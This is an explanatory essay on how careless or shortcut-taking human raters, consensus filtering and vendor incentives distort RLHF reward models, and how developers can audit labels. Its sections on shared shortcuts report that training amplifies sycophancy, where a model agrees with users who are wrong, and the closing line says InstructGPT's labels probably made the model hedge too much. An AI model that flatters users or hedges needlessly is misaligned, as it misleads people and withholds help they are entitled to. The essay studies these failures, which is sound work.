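Here p is the probability that a rater prefers A, and the right-hand side is the log odds of that choice. A 60/40 preference gives a gap of 0.41, and an 80/20 preference gives 1.39. Most pairs get only a few labels, so the reward model estimates these gaps from many similar pairs. The calculations below show what it would learn from plenty of data.

When the developer trains the main model on these scores, a penalty of strength λ limits its drift from its starting version. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ), as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). With λ = 0.5, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a gap of 1.39 multiplies them by 16.

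### Rushed work

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater's care with a single number, the effort rate η. It is the share of tasks the rater judges carefully, and they model the rest as coin flips. If a careful rater prefers A with probability p, then

recorded share for A = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If p = 0.8 and η = 0.7, then 70 of 100 verdicts are careful, and 56 of those favor A. The other 30 are guesses, and 15 of them favor A. That gives A 71 verdicts instead of 80, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 6 instead of 16.

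Guessing shrinks the gap most where careful raters are nearly unanimous. This table uses the same effort rate of 0.7.

| Careful raters | Record shows | True gap | Learned gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 57/43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 80/20 | 71/29 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 95/5 | 81.5/18.5 | 2.94 | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99/1 | 84.3/15.7 | 4.60 | 1.68 | 37% |

A reward model trained on these labels distinguishes poorly between serious and disastrous faults. It scores an answer that 99% of careful raters would reject only slightly lower than one that 95% would reject.

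Raters working against a timer, or forbidden to skip subjects they don't know, probably guess more on long and technical answers. Gaps then shrink more for those answers than for others, so the developer can't fully compensate by lowering λ, as it could if every gap shrank by the same proportion. Suppose η is 0.9 for casual chat and 0.3 for medical questions. An 80/20 preference then produces a gap of 1.21 in chat and 0.36 in medicine, so training pushes the model much harder to improve its chat than its medical advice.

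Rushed work also increases the number of labels a developer needs. A preference shows up as a distance from 50/50, and guessing shrinks that distance from p − ½ to η(p − ½). The random error in a share estimated from n labels is roughly 1/(2√n). For the distance to be twice the random error, the developer needs

n = 1 / (η²(p − ½)²)

For a 60/40 preference, 100 labels from careful raters provide about as much information as 200 labels made at an effort rate (η) of 0.7, or 400 at η = 0.5. At $10 a comparison, each label made at η = 0.7 is worth $4.90, because it takes about two of them to match one careful label.

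The same relationship appears in theoretical work on training with noisy preferences, which usually measures noise by the flip rate ε, the share of verdicts that are wrong. If a share 1 − η of verdicts are guesses, half of those are right by luck, so ε = (1 − η)/2 and 1 − 2ε = η. Im and Li (2025) found in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which equals 1/η².

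Buying more labels reduces random error but doesn't restore the gap. With an effort rate of 0.7, a million labels would give a very precise estimate of the share of raters who chose A, but that estimate would be 71%.

### How much guessing training can tolerate

Experiments suggest that training still works well with a moderate amount of random error in the labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on real human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They had a much smaller model write eight answers to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. The reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers added a chosen share of errors to its picks. Some errors were purely random, and others were more likely on close pairs. The researchers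 then trained the small model on these labels and measured how often its new answers beat its old ones.

When fewer than 30% of verdicts were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of verdicts were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when the verdicts carried no information. The kind of error made little difference.

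Close comparisons leave less room for carelessness than easy ones because even careful raters disagree on them. If every pair had one right answer, a 30% error rate would correspond to an effort rate (η) of only 0.4, so rushing would seem almost harmless. But when careful raters split 80/20, 20% of verdicts go against the majority before anyone guesses. That share rises to 29% at η = 0.7 and to 41% at η = 0.3, where performance falls steeply.

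Those models are small and old, but newer experiments broadly agree. Im and Li trained Llama models to recognize statements expressing particular attitudes, and reversed up to 50% of the labels. Accuracy fell much less when the model already represented the two kinds of statement very differently. An instruction-trained model with 8 billion parameters tolerated more wrong labels than a base model with 3 billion. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), rewards followed nearly the same trend with scale when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong. However, the theory predicts that training on noisy labels needs more comparisons to reach that trend.

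*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, which comes closer to the effort-rate model. It tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Random labels | Approximate effort rate | Overall score | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% |
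| 100% | 0 | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% |

A reward model trained on labels that are three-quarters random still does well on ordinary chat, but is little better than chance on hard questions. Developers pay experts mainly for hard questions, so a good overall score may hide poor performance where expert labels matter most to them.

A developer that checks only accuracy can also miss a shrinking gap between the two answers' scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. Accuracy held up with as many as 30% of labels reversed, but the average gap halved at 16% for one model and at 33% for a larger one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and under the formula, random guessing shrinks the gap without changing the order.

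In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model got steadily worse as the share of reversed labels rose to 10% and 20%, while the paper's own type of reward model peaked higher with that much noise than with none. The new model also degraded far less when half the labels were reversed. Labels reversed at that rate carry no information about quality, so whatever the model still got right presumably came from knowledge it had before this training.

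### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

A common way to clean up labels is to have several people judge each pair and discard the pairs they disagree on. Suppose three raters independently judge 1,000 pairs, careful raters would split 60/40 on each pair, and only the pairs with unanimous judgments are kept.

1. All three raters choose the more popular answer in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, or 216 pairs.
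2. All three choose the less popular answer in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases, or 64 pairs.
3. The raters disagree on the other 720 pairs, which drop out.
4. The more popular answer wins 216 of the remaining 280 pairs, or 77%.

After filtering, the recorded preference is 77/23. Filtering cubes the odds, which triples their logarithm, so the score gap also triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. A majority vote, which keeps every pair, has a milder effect and produces a 65/35 preference with a gap of 0.61.

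Filtering doesn't undo the effect of rushing either, and it can make rushed labels look more decisive than careful ones. It turns the rushed 71/29 record from the earlier example into 94/6, with a gap of 2.69, nearly double the true gap of 1.39.

A vendor judged on agreement gains from this kind of filter, because two raters agree on only 52% of 60/40 pairs but on 100% of the pairs that survive. The vendor also has a reason to favor easy pairs, since it has to buy about 11 verdicts for each unanimous 60/40 pair, compared with 3.5 for a 95/5 pair. If a batch starts as half 60/40 pairs and half 95/5 pairs, the 60/40 pairs make up only a quarter of what is left after filtering. The vendor can save more by teaching raters a rule for close cases, such as choosing the answer with more detail, because raters who follow the same rule agree.

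For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA and Scale AI kept the three closest of up to five ratings per answer, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. This raised weighted kappa for helpfulness, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.465 to 0.706. Discarding answers on which the remaining raters were still far apart raised it to 0.791. In all, the two companies excluded about half of the ratings.

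Some of this rise was probably a real improvement. NVIDIA and Scale clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, and at least two people reviewed each rating. But Scale also removed ratings from people who often disagreed with others, and the published kappa figures don't separate the effect of that removal from the effect of better judgment.

Much of that dissent is legitimate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the ratings that the published HelpSteer2 leaves out and also studied MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in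 the answers played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 14% of those in MultiPref.

Reward models trained on combined verdicts lose most of this information. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A main model trained on such scores learns to satisfy one group of users as if nobody disagreed with them. Zhang and colleagues were better able to identify divided pairs with a reward model that used every verdict and predicted a range of scores. A developer can train such a model only if it gets the individual verdicts.

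Filtering can still be worth the lost data. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, Gao and colleagues got better results by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality, even though this discarded more than half of the data. Filtering didn't help with random errors, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Their filter also used the true scores, which developers don't have. HelpSteer2 contains only about 10,000 pairs, yet a reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on HH-RLHF. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and RewardBench uses questions with clear right answers, so it can't measure what a model has lost on questions that divide people.

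Ties can also be useful, because a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length alone should not raise the reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on earlier findings that training on ties makes models rely less on such irrelevant features, and selects the ties that help most. A filter that keeps only decisive judgments discards this evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, left ties out of reward model training for HelpSteer3-Preference.

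### Shortcuts that many raters share

A rater in a hurry can choose the longer answer instead of guessing at random, which is just as fast and looks more like judgment. Suppose raters judge 70% of pairs carefully and choose the longer answer in the other 30%. This table compares the resulting gaps with those from random guessing.

| Pair | Careful work | 30% coin flips | 30% choose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
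| Better answer is longer (80/20) | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Better answer is shorter (80/20) | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Equally good, gap in favor of the longer | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

Random guesses weaken the reward model's preference for good answers but don't create a preference for anything else. The shortcut of picking the longer answer gives the longer of two equally good answers a bonus of 0.62, and with λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds that the AI model writes the longer one by 3.4. If raters use the shortcut on more than 37.5% of pairs, the reward model scores the longer answer higher even when 80% of careful raters would prefer the shorter one. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the bonus more precise, and consensus filtering triples the bonus.

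The same arithmetic applies to any trait raters can see at a glance, such as a confident tone, headings or phrases that resemble the guidelines. In the lisinopril example, the neatly formatted answer would get the bonus, and the plain one with the warning about ibuprofen would not. Raters who ask the same chatbot to choose for them would likewise pass on its preferences.

Random errors can also lead a reward model to rely on length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed at random, which left the labels with no information about quality.

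Errors can do more damage when they depend on the answers themselves. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested errors whose likelihood depended on features such as length. Performance fell quickly with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Methods designed to resist noise did better, and the best one learned which pairs were probably mislabeled.

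*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. Shapira and colleagues studied the same process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They proved that mild training increases agreement if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them.

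Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. This is good evidence that the reward models' bias causes the sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters.

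Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Meta's raters for Llama 2 did both jobs.

Working conditions at a vendor could produce a shared bias as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence on stress comes from content moderation. Their calculation of how shared conditions affect the data applies beyond stress. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between verdicts within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but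 a developer that relies on the number of raters may greatly overestimate how many independent opinions it has bought.

### What a developer can repair

Random guessing is the easiest fault to correct, provided the developer knows how common it is. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the training penalty so that random errors cancel out on average:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

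With η = 0.7, ε is 0.15, and the correction restores the true 80/20 preference from a 71/29 record. It can't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs about twice as many labels. If the developer wrongly believes that η is 0.5 and sets ε to 0.25, it will overcorrect 71/29 to 92/8, and the reward model will learn a gap of 2.44 instead of 1.39. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by testing several values, but a single value will not fit if raters guess more on hard questions.

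Comparisons alone don't reveal the effort rate. Careful raters with a 71/29 preference and rushed raters with an underlying 80/20 preference produce identical records. Only a separate test of the raters, such as re-judging a sample, can distinguish the two groups.

A developer can correct for a shortcut if it suspects the right one and has the vendor's records of who made each label. The method in *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates each rater's bias toward a trait the developer names, such as length. In its experiments, correcting for length did not remove a bias toward a second trait.

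Removing the influence of length can go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made scores depend less on length but also made reward models less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. The paper also warns that training may exploit another shortcut once the developer blocks one.

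Another option is to check the labels with models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With a weaker reward model, they agreed with only 69% and 57%, so they judged more than four in ten of its reversals wrong. The method works if the checking models are good, but models that have learned the raters' shortcut will reverse the labels of the careful minority.

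A developer can partly reverse the effect of consensus filtering. If it knows the vendor kept only unanimous verdicts from three raters, it can divide the learned reward gap between two responses by three. But it can't tell which pairs raters disagreed on without the discarded verdicts, and a vendor that delivers one final label per pair may not mention the filtering.

A shortcut that raters share is hardest to detect when the test data comes from the same vendor. Suppose raters automatically choose the longer answer on 45% of pairs and judge the rest carefully. On pairs where 80% of careful raters would prefer the shorter answer, 56% of the vendor's labels would favor the longer one, so the reward model would learn to score it higher. The model would match 56% of the vendor's held-out labels on these pairs, the most any model could, but only 20% of careful raters would agree with it.

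## Experiments on auditing and paying raters

Labels alone don't show how carefully raters worked, so a developer has to test the raters to find out. An expert can judge some of their pairs again, raters can judge the same pair twice, or someone can plant questions with known answers, called golden questions. Most research on how many such checks a developer needs relies on formulas and simulated raters. The best evidence on who should run the checks comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

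### Why expert checks take so many labels

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the effort rate η, start with a company that has an expert re-judge a random sample of one rater's pairs. The company counts how often the two agree:

chance of agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clear the preferences are. For a single pair, it is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. The company averages this value over all pairs. The table assumes that p and q are equal for each pair.

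| Careful people split | c | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| 80/20 | 0.36 | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| 60/40 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 51.6% |

On 60/40 pairs, a rater who always guesses agrees with the expert 50% of the time, compared with 52% for a rater who is always careful.

Suppose c averages 0.3, and the company wants to tell a rater with η = 1 from one with η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error each way. Agreement moves only from 65% to 62%. If a and b are the two agreement rates, the number of checks needed is roughly

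n = (1.645 × [√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))] / (a − b))²

where 1.645 is the normal-curve value for a 5% error. This comes to about 2,800 checks. A rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week takes almost three weeks to produce that many labels, and an expert who spends ten minutes on each would need 467 hours to check them.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a minimum for four public datasets that no test can beat, even one that uses the exact proportions in which careful raters would split on every pair. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), a company needs 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. It needs far fewer on the fourth, a curated Skywork collection in which most preferences are clear.

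The minimum is much lower than 2,800 because a single expert's verdict is noisy. If every pair splits 77/23, c is 0.3, and the theoretical minimum for the same error rates is about 200 checks. A company that knew the majority view on every pair and counted matches would need about 680. Most of the remaining difference comes from experts who reasonably side with the minority on some pairs.

The range of 100 to 500 is only a rough guide, because Liu and colleagues did not test actual raters. They took the splits of opinion from reward models for two datasets, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and from averaged human ratings for HelpSteer. Still, their practical objection is hard to answer. A company that can afford to have experts check several hundred labels per rater every week could have those experts do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

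### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing raters with themselves. The company mixes some pairs into a rater's work twice and counts how often the two verdicts match:

chance of a match = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The term δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. At δ = 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 matches 86%. By the same calculation as before, about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart without an expert, compared with 2,800 expert checks.

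This advantage depends on why raters split 60/40 on a pair. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, each will give the same verdict twice. But if every person picks A six times in ten, even a careful rater will repeat their first verdict only 52% of the time, and repeated pairs will work no better than expert checks. Liu and colleagues assume δ is small and the same for every pair. They set it at 0.02 in their main simulations of pay and tried values up to 0.2. A developer could measure δ by paying a few trusted people to judge the same pairs a week apart.

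The figure of 110 could also be too low or too high. Raters may remember a pair and repeat their first answer. If they do this for half of their guesses, the careless rater's match rate rises to 91% and the company needs about 430 repeats. The formula also treats a rater as careful on both viewings of a pair or on neither. If raters can read a pair properly the first time and guess the second time, the careless rater matches only 79% of the time and about 40 repeats are enough.

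The main weakness of a bonus for consistency is that it would reward raters who take shortcuts. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent 100% of the time, more often than a careful rater. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice is just as consistent, provided the chatbot chooses the same way each time. A shortcut shared by many raters distorts a reward model more than random guessing does.

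Swapping the order of the two answers exposes raters who always click on the left, but not those who favor the longer answer. To catch them, a developer needs pairs on which careful people prefer the shorter answer. If 80% of careful people do, ten such pairs easily separate a careful rater from one who always picks the longer answer. An otherwise careful rater who automatically picks the longer answer on only 30% of pairs chooses the shorter one 56% of the time, and catching that rater takes about 40 pairs. To catch raters who copy a chatbot's choices, a developer needs pairs on which experts disagree with popular chatbots, and has to replace those pairs as the chatbots improve.

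### Bonuses and pay per check

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay raters once it has these checks. A bonus contract pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays more for each check passed. They measure how much worse off the company is under each contract than it would be if it could see raters' effort directly.

With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

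- 1/√(I × n × log n) for a bonus contract
- 1/(I × n) for a linear contract

They also prove that no contract's shortfall can shrink faster than the linear contract's as the number of checks grows. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its original size and the bonus contract's to 44%. At 10,000 checks, the shortfalls are 1% and 7% of their size at 100 checks.

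The bonus does worse because raters can adjust their effort in small steps. Suppose a rater needs 90 matches out of 100 to earn it and would average 97 by working carefully. The rater can relax until the average is a little above 90, but will then sometimes lose the whole bonus through bad luck. People dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. Under a linear contract, one unlucky check reduces the rater's pay very little.

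If raters could only choose between a few fixed levels of effort, the bonus would do much better, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. That assumption seems less realistic, since raters can always reduce their effort slightly, for example by reading one paragraph fewer.

I is the information in each check, which equals c²/(1 − c²η²) at the effort level the company wants. Repeated pairs use the same formula with c = 1 − δ. For a target of η = 0.9, an expert check with c = 0.3 carries 0.097 units of information and a repeated pair with δ = 0.1 carries 2.36. That is about 24 times as much, so the choice of check can matter as much as the choice of contract.

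These rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they can't show which contract is better with 20 checks. In simulations, linear contracts closed the gap faster, and repeated pairs had their largest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs are close. But the simulations relied on formulas the researchers chose for the rater's dislike of effort and the value of good data. They also didn't allow for raters learning that they can earn full pay by picking the longer answer.

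### Golden questions

The company doesn't need experts or repeated pairs for questions whose right answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract in which the company estimates a rater's effort from their answers to such questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The paper proves that the slower bonus rate applies to a broad class of estimates, including quality scores for answers that raters write themselves. It also points out that the pass mark in a bonus contract gives the company clearer control over effort than a linear contract does.

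They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. Each should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. Their method runs a reward model over the unlabeled pairs and picks those where the model is most confident. People can then remove unsuitable pairs. To test this, they compared a reward model's choices with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of them, the model matched more than 90% of the preferences on the 10% of pairs where it was most confident.

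A company needs far fewer checks if it uses questions whose answers are certain. If careful raters get 99% of golden questions right, the company can set 60 of them and allow two mistakes. A careful rater will then pass 98% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions will pass 4% of the time.

The experiment was much smaller, with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They were asked to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were golden questions, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 people, these two questions contained an added sentence that told them which answer to select. The other 45 saw the questions without it.

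| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the added sentence | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Without it | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues plausibly conclude that disguised questions are better at identifying good raters, but 45 people judging seven pairs each is too little data to show it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and the margin of error on that difference is at least nine points. The experiment also can't show whether golden questions make people work harder, because everyone had the same chance of a bonus. With only two questions, the incentive was also weak. Someone who guessed on a fifth of the pairs and judged the rest correctly would still earn the bonus 81% of the time.

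The two rules for choosing questions also conflict. Pairs with nearly certain answers tend to be easy, so a rater can get them right at a glance and guess on the difficult pairs, where care matters most. If the reward model that selects the questions favors long responses, it will tend to choose questions on which the longer response counts as right, and a rater who just picks the longer response will pass.

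### When the vendor runs the tests

Both papers describe a company that deals directly with its raters. Adding a vendor changes how much the developer can learn from a test score, because the vendor may write the test questions, know where they appear and earn more when raters do well.

A vendor that writes its own golden questions can make them too easy without meaning to deceive, since it is supposed to choose questions whose answers are certain. Suppose raters get 97% of obvious pairs right but guess on half of the others. A vendor that tests them only on obvious pairs can truthfully report 97% accuracy.

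The vendor can also withdraw questions that raters often get wrong, on the grounds that they are ambiguous. If raters answer 88 of 100 questions correctly and the vendor drops eight of the ones they missed, the score rises to 96%. Some of those questions probably should be dropped, because answer keys contain mistakes, but the developer can't tell from the score how many.

A vendor that knows which questions are golden can send them to its best raters or allow more time for them, without telling the raters why, because it assigns the work.

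Raters may also find golden questions by comparing their tasks, a danger that Liu, Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a project has 1,000 raters, each of whom gets 60 golden questions drawn at random from a pool of 300, while each ordinary pair goes to three raters. If ten raters compare their task lists, about 62% of the golden questions will appear on at least two lists, and almost no ordinary pairs will. With a pool of 3,000, the figure falls below 2%, but somebody has to find 3,000 questions with reliable answers.

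How the developer pays matters most. If the developer pays the vendor more for a higher score, and the vendor runs the test and reports the score, the report is no more reliable than the contractor's count of faulty pieces in Tirole's model. A bonus meant for careful raters may not reach them, because the vendor decides what they earn.

Paying the vendor by results does have one advantage if the developer runs the checks. The vendor's pay depends on the work of hundreds of raters, so the risk of an unlucky check should matter much less to it than to one rater. Liu and colleagues show that the shortfall disappears, even with few checks, when the party being paid is indifferent to risk. A developer could therefore pay the vendor for each check its batch passes and leave the vendor to motivate the raters.

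### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose the customer. The rules already limited how long an auditor could serve the same factory and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

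Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
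- Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck plants under the old system. This table gives the approximate share of readings within legal limits across eight pollutants.

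| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% were over it when rechecked. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks.

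Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliant readings at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The change therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the program.

Pollution at those plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. If vendors respond the same way, they will mainly fix the faults that carry the heaviest penalties.

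The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees alone would have done little, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

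A vendor's quality checkers closely resemble the old auditors in one respect, since both depend for their income on the business they inspect. The checkers' conflict of interest is arguably worse, because they work for the vendor and it can tell them what to do.

Pollution is much easier to recheck than labels, however. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so one large discrepancy is good evidence that something is wrong. Two careful people can disagree about which of two answers is better, so a developer needs many rechecks to learn what the colleges could learn from a few. The regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, while a developer can only refuse payment or change vendors. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that independent checks can make inspectors more honest, but the 80% figure can't be assumed to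 hold for labeling.

The experiment also doesn't show that developers should pay raters directly, because the central fund paid the inspectors, while the factory owners still paid their own workers.

### What a developer would have to run itself

A developer that wants the benefits of the Gujarat reforms would have to choose the sample of labels, hire the checkers and pay them itself. It should draw the sample at random after delivery, so that the vendor can't prepare the labels the checkers will see. It should pay the checkers the same whatever they find and have someone else recheck part of their work.

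The developer can afford this because it doesn't need to grade every rater. The 2,800 expert checks in the earlier example can measure the average effort behind a whole delivery, and would have been about 1% of the last weekly batch of comparisons that Meta bought for Llama 2.

To find individual careless raters, the developer also has to control the hidden tests. In projects like NVIDIA's, the developer supplies the pairs, so it can plant golden questions without telling the vendor. Repeated pairs are harder to use because the same person has to judge both copies. If the vendor assigns work at random among 200 raters, the second copy will reach the same rater only once in 200 times, and the vendor can find duplicates by searching the file. The developer therefore has to run the labeling software, or at least control who gets which pair. Running the software also gives it the original times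 and verdicts, with a stable code for each rater.

This table shows the cost of each check for a hypothetical order of 100,000 comparisons at $10 each, split equally among 200 raters. Expert checkers cost $100 an hour.

| Check | Amount | Cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts re-judge delivered labels | 2,800 in total | $47,000 | A vendor whose average η is 0.8 instead of 1 |
| Repeated pairs | 10 per rater | $20,000 | Raters who guess every time |
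| Golden questions | 60 per rater | $120,000 | Raters who guess on a fifth of pairs, including easy ones |

Together they add about 19% to a $1 million order, not counting the work of writing golden questions. A developer could save money by giving most raters only a few golden questions and giving more to raters whose results leave doubt. It should also make the shorter or plainer answer the correct one in about half of the questions, so that the test also catches raters who judge by length or layout.

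In Gujarat, the average audit fee was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so many auditors had probably not taken them all. A developer can easily check its own order for the same warning sign. If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes and raters earn $30 an hour, each comparison costs $7.50 in wages, so a vendor that charges $6 can't be paying for careful work.

The other sign is a cluster of results that barely meet the target. Suppose a contract requires 97% accuracy, the labels' true accuracy is 97.5%, and the vendor checks 200 labels from each batch. Nearly one batch in four should miss the target by chance. If 50 batches in a row score between 97% and 98%, the vendor is probably correcting or selecting the results before it reports them. It may only be redoing bad batches, which would be good, but the developer should ask for the original scores.

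The developer can tie part of the vendor's payment to the results of its own checks, preferably by paying a small amount for each check passed. Paying raters directly would stop the vendor from keeping their bonuses, but it could help make the developer the raters' joint employer. A compromise is to require the vendor to pass on a fixed share of any bonus, though even that might count as control over raters' pay.

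Independent checkers can still make the same mistakes as the raters. For example, checkers who followed OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT would have approved the labels that probably made the model hedge too much.
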